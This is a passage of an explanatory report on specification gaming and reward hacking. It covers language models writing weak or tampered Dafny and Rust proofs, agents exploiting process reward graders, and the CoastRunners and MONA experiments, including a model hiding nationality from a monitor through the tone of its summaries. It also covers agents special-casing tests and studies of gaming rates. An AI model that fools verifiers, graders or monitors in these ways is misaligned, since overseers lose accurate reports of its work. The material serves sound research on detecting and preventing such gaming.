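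The group's own system, VCG, follows the convention strictly. It rejects any component without a postcondition tied to the specification. On two sets of problems in the programming language Rust, some fully verified programs still failed tests that the system had not seen:

| Benchmark | Attempts | Fully verified | Verified programs that failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 2,080 | 1,080 | 124 (11.5%) |
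| VeriContest (LeetCode problems) | 6,870 | 1,545 | 229 (14.8%) |

A verified program may fail a hidden test because its specification is weak. For the list problem, the specification might accept any number that is at least zero, so a function that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would pass verification. But a program can also fail a hidden test because the translation from Dafny went wrong, the program ran out of time, or the test is mistaken. Vempaty and colleagues do not say how many failures each cause accounts for.

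Of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that were verified and passed the tests, only 535 (40.7%) met all four of the benchmark's criteria, which include having a postcondition that accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones. A correct program can therefore come with a specification that an incorrect program would also satisfy.

### When a weak proof counts as gaming

Most of the programs Claude wrote for HumanEval followed the example in its prompt, so it would be a mistake to conclude that it gamed the verifier. The example, copied from the original method, contained a function with no postcondition. It instead listed some expected results, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. Claude was not asked to prove that its answers were right. Vempaty and colleagues consider this explanation plausible, but they did not test other prompts, and all their main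 results come from one family of models.

The acceptance rate was misleading because someone who reads that the verifier accepted 99.1% of programs may think those programs were proved correct. If a developer rewarded a model for acceptance and let it write its own postconditions, the easiest way to earn the reward would be to game it by leaving the postconditions out.

Choosing between methods by their acceptance rates creates a similar pressure without any training. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods in which language models write contracts (preconditions and postconditions) for Rust functions. With GPT-4o, the verifier accepted 77.0% of AutoVerus's results and 73.4% of StarVerus's. But only 87.4% of AutoVerus's results passed a check that rejects postconditions that are always true, compared with 99.6% of StarVerus's. A developer who went by acceptance alone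 would have picked AutoVerus over StarVerus, even though more of its postconditions were always true.

Wang and colleagues checked 7,081 accepted results for whether the contract was trivial, whether it gave the right verdict on sample inputs and outputs, and whether a verifier could prove it equivalent to a reference contract. Only 42.3% passed all three checks, 53.5% failed at least one, and the rest had incomplete checks.

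The 53.5% figure overstates what the study established. More than half of those results failed only because the verifier could not prove the contracts equivalent, and a failed proof doesn't show that they differ. The rest, about 24% of all accepted results, had direct evidence of a difference, usually a specific input and output that the contract judged wrongly. The five models tested included GPT-4o and Llama 4, so newer models may do better.

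Completely empty contracts were rare, at about 1.5% of accepted results. More often, a contract was true but omitted an important requirement. For example, one function had to return a shortest list from a collection. Its contract required the result to be as short as the shortest list in the collection, but did not require it to come from the collection. Given a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], the contract would accept [9].

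### Tampering with the specification or the proof

A developer can prevent some of these problems by supplying the specification and letting the model write only the code and the proof. The model may still be able to change the specification or switch off part of the verification. Dafny lets programmers switch off parts of the verification because they sometimes need to postpone a proof or rely on code from elsewhere. The command "assume" tells the verifier to accept a statement without proof. Anything follows from a false statement, so a program that assumes "false" can prove any postcondition. Other markings tell the verifier to skip a function.

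Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, describe a system in which a language model repeatedly revises a Dafny program in response to the verifier's error messages. It puts every version through several checks:

- A program compares the preconditions and postconditions with the originals and rejects the file if any are missing.
- A text search rejects commands that bypass the proof.
- Dafny verifies the file.
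- Another language model looks for tricks that the other checks can miss, such as redefining a condition in the specification so that it is always true.

Comparing the postconditions isn't enough to catch the last trick. If a postcondition reads "the result is sorted", a model can leave it unchanged and redefine "sorted" to be always true. A stricter comparison would also cover every definition the specification relies on, as Breen and colleagues require when they score results on their own benchmark.

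Such checks show what the developers guarded against, but not how often models try it. Wang and colleagues cite a study of another benchmark, LiveFMBench, which reported that gaming the prover inflated models' measured accuracy. This kind of tampering is easier to recognise as gaming than a missing postcondition, because the model has a specification and gets its proof accepted without meeting it. It is also easier to prevent, because a developer can keep the specification in a file that the model cannot edit and forbid the commands that skip proofs, without having to understand the program.

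### Testing the specification itself

Weak specifications are harder to catch than tampering, because the verifier has nothing to compare a specification with. Developers can use three kinds of outside evidence.

Negative tests check whether a specification rejects wrong answers. A good postcondition should do this as well as accept right answers. In the shortest-list example, testing the answer [9] would expose the missing requirement. But someone has to think of a wrong answer that the specification accepts. Testing [1, 2] would not help, because the contract already rejects it for being too long.

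Mutation testing measures how thorough a set of tests is. Wang and colleagues took contracts they had proved equivalent to a reference, changed each one slightly, and checked whether their sample inputs and outputs revealed the change.

| Change to the contract | Changed contracts | Changes that the tests revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter precondition | 394 | 391 |
| Looser precondition | 62 | 46 |
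| Looser postcondition | 415 | 334 |
| Stricter postcondition | 72 | 0 |

The looser postconditions matter most for gaming because they accept wrong programs, and the tests missed about a fifth of these postconditions. The zero in the last row comes from how the researchers built the tests. They kept a stricter postcondition only if the program still satisfied it, and they got the right answers for the tests by running a program that should behave the same way. If a program always happens to return the first of several equally short lists, no right answer in the tests can show that a contract wrongly requires the first one. Such a contract accepts no wrong programs, but it would reject other correct ones.

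Tests can also fail to detect a missing condition when another condition rejects the same invalid inputs. One contract required a number N to be greater than zero and a list to have exactly N items. Deleting the first condition did not change the test results, because every invalid input in the tests also had a list of the wrong length.

In an independent formalisation, a second person writes the specification separately, and a verifier tries to prove that each version implies the other for all inputs. If only one person remembered that the list must come from the collection, the proof fails in one direction, which shows where to look for the omission. Of the contracts that passed every available sample test in Wang and colleagues' study, the verifier proved only 63.2% equivalent to the reference. Some of the remaining contracts may still be equivalent, because verifiers don't find every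 proof.

The reference can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues selected 61 suspicious references out of 762 and judged that 36 of them probably had defects. When they restored a missing requirement to one reference, 10 of the 11 generated contracts that had failed against it were equivalent to the corrected version. Their sample tests relied on the same references, so the tests and the comparisons with references were not fully independent evidence.

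All three methods miss requirements that nobody thought to write down. Breen and colleagues translated 250 competition problems into Dafny and reviewed the specifications against the original problem statements. The specifications described the right answers but generally set no limits on time or memory. The verifier accepted 127 programs for the easy and medium problems, but only 38 of them passed the competition's original tests. Of the rest, 83 ran out of time and 6 ran out of memory, and none gave a wrong answer.

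Part of the slowness comes from translating Dafny into Python, but Breen and colleagues also note that a model can choose a slow method because it is easier to verify. Two people who formalised these problems independently could both have left out the time limit, and the verifier would then have proved their versions equivalent. The original tests exposed the slow programs because the competition's organisers had set time limits.

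## How procedural specifications are gamed

The slow Dafny programs met every written requirement, and a longer list would have excluded them. People can avoid writing such a list by rewarding an agent for useful steps or by letting a process determine its objective. But an agent can repeat a rewarded step without making progress toward the goal, and it can influence the process that determines its objective.

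### The boat that never finished

CoastRunners is a boat-racing computer game. Most people think the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players score points by hitting targets along the route and get nothing directly for progress round the course. OpenAI used the game to test learning algorithms, assuming that a high score would mean a good race.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the trained agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after each hit. It steered the boat in a large circle there, hitting the targets just as they came back. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but the agent still scored 20% more on average than human players.

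A simplified version shows why an agent would prefer the loop. Suppose that circling earns 1 point every third step, while finishing the race takes 20 steps and earns 30 points. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two plans are worth

circling: 0.99³ + 0.99⁶ + 0.99⁹ + … = 0.99³ / (1 − 0.99³) ≈ 33

finishing: 30 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 24.5

so the agent circles. A prize of 45 points would make finishing worth about 37 and solve the problem for this agent. But an agent with a discount factor of 0.999 gives more weight to the future. For that agent the loop is worth about 333 and the larger prize only 44.

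### Shaping rewards that cancel out

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported a similar loop in 1998. They rewarded an agent riding a simulated bicycle for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles. Each circle increased its total reward, because moving away from the goal didn't reduce the total enough to cancel the gain from moving towards it.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known shaping failures to rewards that lack a particular form. In the form they recommend, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. For each move from s to s′, the agent then receives an extra reward of

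F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays when it goes back. Over a whole trajectory, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so the two cancel. (If the task has a last step, the final state needs a potential of zero.) Only the starting state's potential remains, and the agent can't change that, so the shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return.

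Consider a loop through three places with potentials 0, 5 and 8. With a discount factor of 0.99, the three moves earn 4.95, 2.92 and −8. The discounted total is

4.95 + 0.99 × 2.92 − 0.99² × 8 = 0

so going round the loop gains nothing. Similarly, if a raised block had a potential of 0.25, the stacking arm would earn 0.2475 for lifting it and lose 0.0025 for every step it then spent just holding it.

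Ng and colleagues also proved that the condition is necessary. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any change other than potential-based shaping or rescaling the original reward may make a worse policy optimal. Potential-based shaping also satisfies the hackability theorem, because it leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged.

Potential-based shaping also preserves faults in the original reward, because it doesn't change which policy is best. Krakovna and colleagues call the CoastRunners targets a shaping reward, which suggests that the underlying reward was a correct one for finishing the race. But according to OpenAI, the game's score came from the targets. If circling was already the best policy under that score, adding potentials would help an agent learn to circle.

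The guarantee also concerns the best policy, which training may never find. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, this shaping affects learning in the same way as starting the agent with value estimates based on the potentials. The potentials are therefore a first guess about which states are promising. Experience can correct a bad guess, but this may take a long time.

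### Grading the steps of a solution

Language models solve mathematical problems by writing out a series of steps. Developers can give feedback on the final answer alone (outcome supervision) or on each step (process supervision). A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid step. Outcome supervision rewards this solution, while process supervision is meant to reject it.

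*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on school math problems, using a language model with 70 billion parameters. In one type of process supervision, the model imitated solutions that people had written. In another, people marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions by the model, and the researchers trained a process reward model on these marks.

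Without reward models, training on final answers led to wrong answers on 23.5% of test problems, and imitating human solutions led to 22.3%. The methods differed more in how often solutions with correct final answers contained a wrong step. This happened in 12.4% of such solutions when the researchers trained directly on final answers and used a reward model only to choose among finished solutions, and in 3.8% with their best process-based method. These estimates are noisy because human raters often disagreed. Counting only mistakes that both raters saw lowers the two figures to 2.1% and 0.5%.

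The choice of labels mattered less than these figures suggest. When a reward model had learned only from final answers, the model trained against it made hidden mistakes in 5.5% of cases. This reward model's scores agreed better with people's judgements of the steps than with the final-answer labels it had learned from. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to their set of problems.

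In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected far more data for harder problems. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. A process reward model based on GPT-4 estimated the probability that each step was correct, and multiplied these probabilities to score the solution. When it chose the best of many solutions to each problem, 78.2% of its choices were correct. On recent science and mathematics exams, it chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

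The large process and outcome models had learned from different data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which both kinds of model learned from the same solutions. Process supervision again did better. But they used the scores only to select from at most 1,860 solutions per problem, and did not train the model that wrote the solutions to score higher. Their results therefore show that step grades help to pick out good solutions, but not what happens when a model learns to earn those grades.

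### Steps that please the grader

A step can be correct without helping the model reach the answer. Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24, and a process reward model scores each step from 0 to 1. The table compares three ways of combining the scores.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two planning steps and two correct calculations | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 3.4 | 0.52 | 0.8 |
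| The same, with a mistake at the end | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Six planning steps and no calculation | 0.9 six times | 5.4 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| The remark that 17 and 24 are whole numbers | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

All three methods rank the correct solution above the mistaken one, so any of them would help to choose between serious attempts. But the sum is highest for endless planning, and the product and the minimum score are highest for the useless remark. Training a model on any of the three would therefore reward one of these behaviors more than solving the problem.

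Reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards for each step. When Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Stop Summation*, their models learned to write planning steps without solving anything, and training collapsed almost at once. When they used the lowest step score instead, their models performed about as well as models trained on checked final answers, after 30% as many training steps. The researchers still had to deal with replies that contained one step or none. Their best model also received some rewards for correct final answers, which further reduced the gaming.

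In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on competition problems, with the scores of process reward models as the only reward. The scores rose above 0.9 while fewer than 4% of the answers were correct. They attribute about 43% of the gain in reward to changes in style. With a grader from the Skywork family, the model learned to write elaborate but faulty reasoning. With one from the Qwen family, it avoided mistakes by writing very little and leaving out the substance. The Qwen grader scored each answer by its lowest-scoring step, which fits the last row of the table.

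The model had only 1.5 billion parameters and the problems were hard, so its low accuracy may partly reflect a lack of ability. The high scores are still a failure of the graders. In a separate test, Tiwari and colleagues replaced the question above a solution with an unrelated one, and the Qwen grader's scores hardly changed. They also searched for strings that would raise the smaller Skywork grader's scores for faulty solutions. A 100-token string, mostly formatting and connecting words such as "therefore", raised the average from 0.237 to 0.954. The larger Skywork grader was much harder to exploit this way, and the method failed completely on the Qwen grader.

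A model can also raise its score by splitting easy steps into smaller ones. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a reward that gave 40% of its weight to the share of correct steps and 60% to a verdict on the whole solution. If four of five steps are correct, the step component is worth 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32. If the model splits the four correct steps into 19, the component is worth 0.4 × 19/20 = 0.38, although the mistake is still there. The trained models divided simple operations into too many small steps. With a different reward, a model that had failed at its problem added an already solved problem and received full marks.

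These tricks also appear outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded a model for writing critiques that resembled human ones. When the reward measured how many of the human points the model covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. A measure that also penalised irrelevant points worked for longer, but the model eventually began to repeat identical critiques. The process reward then rose while the reward for correct verdicts fell.

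Outcome supervision is not safe either. *ScalePRM* describes a learned outcome grader that worked until about step 400 of training, when performance suddenly collapsed. Cheng and colleagues found that even an automatic check of final answers can approve long, repetitive solutions, and that such samples can ruin a model within five updates. Learned graders of both process and outcome make errors that a model can learn to exploit during training. A check of the final answer at least excludes solutions that never reach an answer.

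*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing learned step grades with programs that check each step against a declared type, for example that a step returns a list of numbers. Such a check is hard to fool on the point it covers, but a list of the right type can contain the wrong numbers. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) uses programs only to impose penalties, so agents can't collect extra reward from them. A judge rewards its software-writing agents for steps such as repeatedly fixing a fault and trying again, and an agent could earn reward by running the same test several times. The programs subtract 1 for patterns like this, but someone still has to list the patterns. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried many designs for rewarding steps, on two sets of problems and three sizes of model, and found none effective.

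### Planning only as far as the overseer can

Some schemes need several steps, none of which looks bad by itself. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method for preventing these even when nobody can detect them. An ordinary agent chooses an action for its immediate reward plus all the later rewards it makes possible. An agent trained with MONA chooses action a in state s to maximise only

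rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent can still learn long plans, but it learns each step because the overseer expects that step to be useful. Later success does not reinforce earlier steps.

In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Suppose that correct tests earn 1 point, however easy they are, and that the code earns the share of tests it passes. With thorough tests the model might earn 1 + 0.6, and with easy ones 1 + 1. Ordinary training therefore favours easy tests. Under MONA both sets of tests earn 1, so easy tests have no advantage. In the actual experiment, ordinary training led to simple tests and code that did badly on a separate, better set of tests.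 MONA earned less of the measured reward, but its code did much better on those separate tests. (The researchers had first prompted the model to program badly, so that there was room for improvement.)

In another experiment, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

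After ordinary training, the model hid a person's nationality in the tone of its summaries. The summary for a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 a year mentioned a very low debt-to-income ratio, while the one for an otherwise identical English teacher included a warning about very little disposable income. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed the same. The monitor may not have caused the hiding. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still avoided them, probably because it already tended to do so before this training.

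The third experiment used a grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. An agent earns 1 for each block it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step, and the episode ends when the camera detects a block going in. An agent that took 10 steps to push in one block would earn 0.90 in total, while one that took 25 steps to obstruct the camera's view and then push in both would earn 1.75. An agent that planned far enough ahead obstructed the camera, but a MONA agent did not. Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many steps ahead the agent planned. Longer planning led to more gaming, but it also helped the agent complete the task when the overseer's estimates were poor.

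MONA makes an agent somewhat less capable, because the agent has no reason to learn a good plan if the overseer can't see why its steps are useful. AlphaGo's Move 37 looked like a blunder to experts, so an expert overseer would probably have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems because they think the loss of capability is not yet justified. They propose it for future systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

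MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step. In the programming task, a model can write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected outputs. An agent still has an incentive to make its next action look good to the overseer. MONA therefore depends on steps being small enough for the overseer to judge.

The approval must also not depend on what actually happens. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The model in training again learned to hide nationality in the tone, because the copy's decisions responded to the tone. Basing approval on results had restored the incentive that MONA removed.

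### When human judgements become the objective

A reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of results can supply the whole objective. The model gives each result a score r, and training adjusts the scores so that the predicted probability of choosing A over B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If people choose A 73% of the time, the model learns to score it about 1 point higher than B.

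Krakovna and colleagues describe a case in which people judged whether a simulated hand was grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was grasping. A reward model could predict the judgements perfectly and still reward this behaviour, because the judges were mistaken. A second camera would expose the mistake, whereas more judgements based on the same view would only confirm it.

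A reward model can also go wrong where it has no judgements to learn from. Developers can then collect new judgements of what the agent has found, but this works only if people can recognise the failure. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites evidence that training on human feedback can make language models more persuasive, so that evaluators accept wrong answers more often.

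### Steering what there is to learn

If an agent acts while people are still forming its objective, it may be able to steer them towards an easy one. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer. Success as a banker gives a reward of 10 and success as a doctor gives 1, because banking is easier to succeed at. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who wants the highest reward asks the mother. By choosing which parent to ask, the child in effect chooses the objective and learns nothing from the answer.

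Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the reward function it should expect to end up with. Let E(R | h) be the average reward function the process would settle on after history h. The process is unriggable if

Σ P(h | π) E(R | h)

is the same for every policy π. In the child's case it is the banker's reward for one policy and the doctor's for another.

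An agent may even accept a guaranteed loss to rig the process. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, whichever career turns out to be right. The child still asks her, because he can then earn 10 − 1 = 9 points, compared with only 1 after asking the father. Yet asking her is worse by the standard of either career. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice.

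The researchers also tested the idea on a small grid containing money for the banker and a stethoscope for the doctor. The agent loses 0.1 reward for each step. If it asks neither parent, the process weights the two careers equally. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct, but the agent could accept the answer of whichever parent it asked first.

| What the parents would say | What the agent learns to do | Reward by its own count | Reward by the mother's answer |
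|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| Any combination, all equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 |

The agent knows the probabilities of the answers from the start. In the first case, it could have gone straight to the money for 9.9, but the process gives banking full weight only after somebody says "banker". In the second case, it avoids a question whose answer it already knows, because hearing "doctor" would make the money worthless to it.

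The process in the last case is unriggable, since both parents are equally likely to say either word. An unriggable process can still go wrong, as another example from Armstrong and colleagues shows. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards, so that it earns a point when the other side wins. Each reward function is still equally likely, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards.

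A stronger condition rules this out. A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment settle the reward function, so that the agent's actions can only reveal it. Armstrong and colleagues explain the difference with instructions about an envelope:

| The agent should maximise the reward function that… | Can it influence the answer? |
|---|---|
| someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago | No |
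| someone will write in the envelope in an hour | Yes, by writing its own |
| someone would have written in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on | No |

The last instruction keeps the benefit of a later decision without letting the agent interfere with it. The agent can still write in the real envelope, but this won't change what would have been there otherwise. However, the agent has to work out what would have happened, and designers have to precisely define phrases such as "someone would have written".

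Preventing rigging can also conflict with human control. Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any process that people can modify while the agent runs to be riggable, which would include the town's regular reviews of its reward. An uninfluenceable process prevents rigging but requires people to get much more right in advance.

### What people would want after reflection

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an objective of this counterfactual type, called coherent extrapolated volition, in 2004. An AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act on the wishes that converge. People would specify the extrapolation process but not the resulting values, an approach known as indirect normativity.

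In 2012, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, sketched how one might give a similar idea a mathematical definition. In outline:

1. Collect enough data about a particular person to pick out a mathematical model of how that person would respond to any input.
2. Define a virtual environment in which the modelled person can think for as long as necessary, with the help of an extremely powerful computer.
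3. Let U be the utility function (a score for every possible outcome) that the modelled person eventually writes down.

The AI system is to maximise U. The process would take impossibly long to run, but nobody has to run it, because the definition determines its output just as a formula determines a distant digit of π. The system would act on its best estimate of U and improve that estimate as it learned more.

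An agent can't rig U, since nothing it does to real people changes the answer to a mathematical question. But the definition can have loopholes like any other specification. The data might fit a model that behaves like the person in every recorded situation but differently in the virtual environment. The modelled person might also become deranged after centuries alone, or write a program on the virtual computer that misleads them. Whatever they wrote would still count under the definition, and a system that maximised U would have no reason to listen when real people objected.

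### Conduct during the learning

Chlipala objects that a system could harm people while it is still finding out what they want. The fastest way to learn people's preferences might be to keep them in vats and run them through one virtual world after another. In a less far-fetched case, a system could take over social media feeds and provoke different emotions to see how people react. People could reasonably object to this manipulation even if the system eventually built a paradise. Designers might want to give the system a starter morality that forbids such methods from the start, but Chlipala doubts that finding one is any easier than the original problem.

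One response is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues introduced in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". A person and a robot share one reward function, which only the person knows, and the robot treats the person's behaviour as evidence about it. The reward applies from the first step, with no separate learning phase that has its own objective, so harm done in order to learn counts as much as any other harm.

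Suppose the robot considers an experiment on people that would give it information worth 20 points. It thinks there is a 90% chance that people would hate the experiment, at a cost of 100, and a 10% chance that they wouldn't mind. The expected value is

20 − 0.9 × 100 = −70

so the robot doesn't run the experiment, although it doesn't yet know what people want. If asking them would provide most of the same information at little cost, it asks.

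This answers Chlipala's objection to a system whose only initial goal is to learn, but it only partly answers his doubt about a starter morality. If the robot started with a 1% probability that people would hate the experiment, the expected value would be 20 − 1 = 19, and the robot would go ahead. The starter morality is now in the robot's initial probabilities. These can't be arbitrary, but they can be rough, since any probability above 20% would stop the experiment in this example.

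The robot also needs a reasonably accurate model of how behaviour reflects wishes. If it assumes that people click only on what they value, it will conclude from their clicks that they want a feed that makes them angry. The standard game also treats the person's reward function as fixed, so it may not cover systems that can change what people want. An agent that relies on that assumption may mistake changes it has caused in people's wishes for discoveries about what they already wanted.

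### Is "run this procedure" a declarative specification?

Someone could rewrite any of these procedures as the statement "the agent maximises the reward function that procedure P produces." Given P's output, this statement sets a standard for the agent's behaviour, so it is declarative in form. A procedural specification therefore seems to be just an indirect declarative one.

That is a fair description when the output doesn't depend on the agent. If the reward function is already sealed in an envelope, an agent that misreads it has made a mistake, and anyone can prove this by opening the envelope. Christiano's U works the same way in principle, although nobody can check it. But if P is still running, the agent can satisfy the statement by changing P's output to something easy. The child who asks the mother does this, and the controlled robot in the maze did something similar when it satisfied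 its "if-then" formula by blocking the other robot.

The rewritten statement provides no standard for judging P itself, just as the will that left the choice of heir to a family vote provided none for judging the vote. To call P's output wrong, people need something to compare it with, such as a description of what they wanted the procedure to find. An assistance game has such a standard because it treats people's behaviour as possibly misleading evidence about their wishes.

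The judges of the simulated hand could have regarded their choices as setting the objective or as evidence of whether the hand was holding the object. If the objective was whatever they preferred on the screen, the hovering hand succeeded. If it was to hold the object, the hand failed and the judges were wrong. The training was the same in both cases, because the reward came from a model of their choices.

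## How language-model agents game written instructions and automatic tests

The tests that a user gives a coding agent can also be either the objective or evidence about it. Suppose the user asks for a function that returns the median, or middle value, of a list of numbers, and supplies ten tests. One test wrongly expects 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, whose median is 2, so correct code passes only nine. The agent can pass all ten by adding a line that returns 3 for exactly that list, which programmers call special-casing. The extra line improves the code only if passing the tests is the objective.

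An agent built on a language model usually works under three specifications at once: the developer's document about how the model should behave, the user's instruction, and the test suite or other grader that scores the result. Code that special-cases the tests satisfies the grader but not the instruction.

### Rules and reasons

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) relies heavily on a chain of command, which settles whose instructions take priority when those of OpenAI, developers and users conflict. Its preamble also gives three goals: to deploy models that empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. OpenAI explains elsewhere that the preamble is not a direct instruction to the model. Benefiting humanity is the company's goal, which it does not want its models to pursue autonomously. The same caution makes sense for OpenAI's reputation,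 since a model that tried to protect it might hide faults in its own work.

*Claude's constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, relies more on reasons. It sets a few hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons, but mostly describes considerations for Claude to weigh. Anthropic compares this to trusting experienced professionals to use their judgement instead of giving them rigid checklists. According to Fortune (2026), the company had previously trained its models on a list of simple principles, such as choosing the response that is least racist or sexist.

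For the median function, the rule "do not special-case test inputs" is easy to check, because a reviewer can search the code for the inputs, but it excludes only one trick. An agent could obey it and still pass every test by making the program exit before the tests run. The stated purpose "the function should return the median of any list" excludes both tricks, and others that nobody has thought of. However, it doesn't settle whether the agent should correct the faulty test, leave it alone or stop and ask, which a one-sentence rule could do.

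A stated purpose also helps only if the model acts on it. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code. They did so despite showing awareness that users would not want this, and they disavowed cheating when asked.

### From a document to a trained model

Developers have to turn a document into training data before it can shape a model. *How to specify an alignment target* describes how Anthropic did this in the original version of Constitutional AI:

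1. A model trained only to be helpful answers prompts that invite harmful replies.
2. The model revises its answers to fit principles from the constitution, and the revised answers become examples for training.
3. A model uses the principles to rank pairs of answers.
4. These rankings, together with human rankings for helpfulness, train a preference model, whose scores serve as rewards.

Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the 2026 constitution is also used to produce synthetic training data and rank responses. In deliberative alignment, OpenAI uses its own specification in a similar way and trains the model to reason about the relevant passages before it answers.

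OpenAI says that its production models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*, and Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always match the constitution's ideals.

Developers also train the same models on tasks with automatic graders, and this training can work against the written character. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested whether training on a written character protects a model from reward hacking. The researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to follow assigned rules and another to hold certain values. They then rewarded both versions and the original model on coding tasks with exploitable graders, and gave them new tasks whose tests contradicted the description. Neither kind of character training prevented reward hacking, and whether the document consisted of rules or reasons made no decisive difference. A larger model with more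 thorough training might resist better.

### Gaming in eight settings

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings, five of which involve no coding, to measure how often trained models game their instructions in ordinary use.

| Setting | Behaviour that counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding the feedback link from rude customers more often than from friendly ones |
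| Email assistant | Telling the user to ignore an email that recommends a rival assistant |
| Sales | Recording invalid sales to reach a quota |
| Multiple choice, revealed score | Choosing a wrong answer that the prompt describes as high-scoring |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choosing a misaligned action because it brings a high reward |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose file is empty |
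| Programming, easy problems | Passing every test, including one with a wrong expected output |
| Programming, hard problems | The same |

In two of the settings, no single action shows gaming, so the researchers compared rates. If a model withheld the feedback link from 30% of rude customers and 5% of friendly ones, its gaming rate would be the difference, 25%. For the email assistant, they compared how it treated the rival's email with how it treated a similar one about replacing a different product, the user's Slack assistant.

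Every leading model in the study gamed at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. Developers have since replaced all three models, so this ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

The study's results on causes may stay relevant for longer. The researchers compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, the second model was the first after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model gamed more often in every pair, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. A model that had gamed in 20% of attempts would reach 26% with the smallest increase and 54% with the largest. The smallest increase came from a pair whose first model had already learned from examples of reasoning. In the other three pairs, the increase was at least 56%.

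The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% elsewhere. Much of the reinforcement learning had used coding problems, so the models may have learned similar exploits during training. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't inspect what training had rewarded in the leading models, so they couldn't separate learned exploits from the effects of a general style of reasoning. Some of the difference may also reflect ability, because the weaker models had trouble making progress in the more complicated settings, whether honestly or not.

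Letting a model reason for longer had a smaller effect. All six models whose reasoning effort the researchers could vary gamed more at high effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning.

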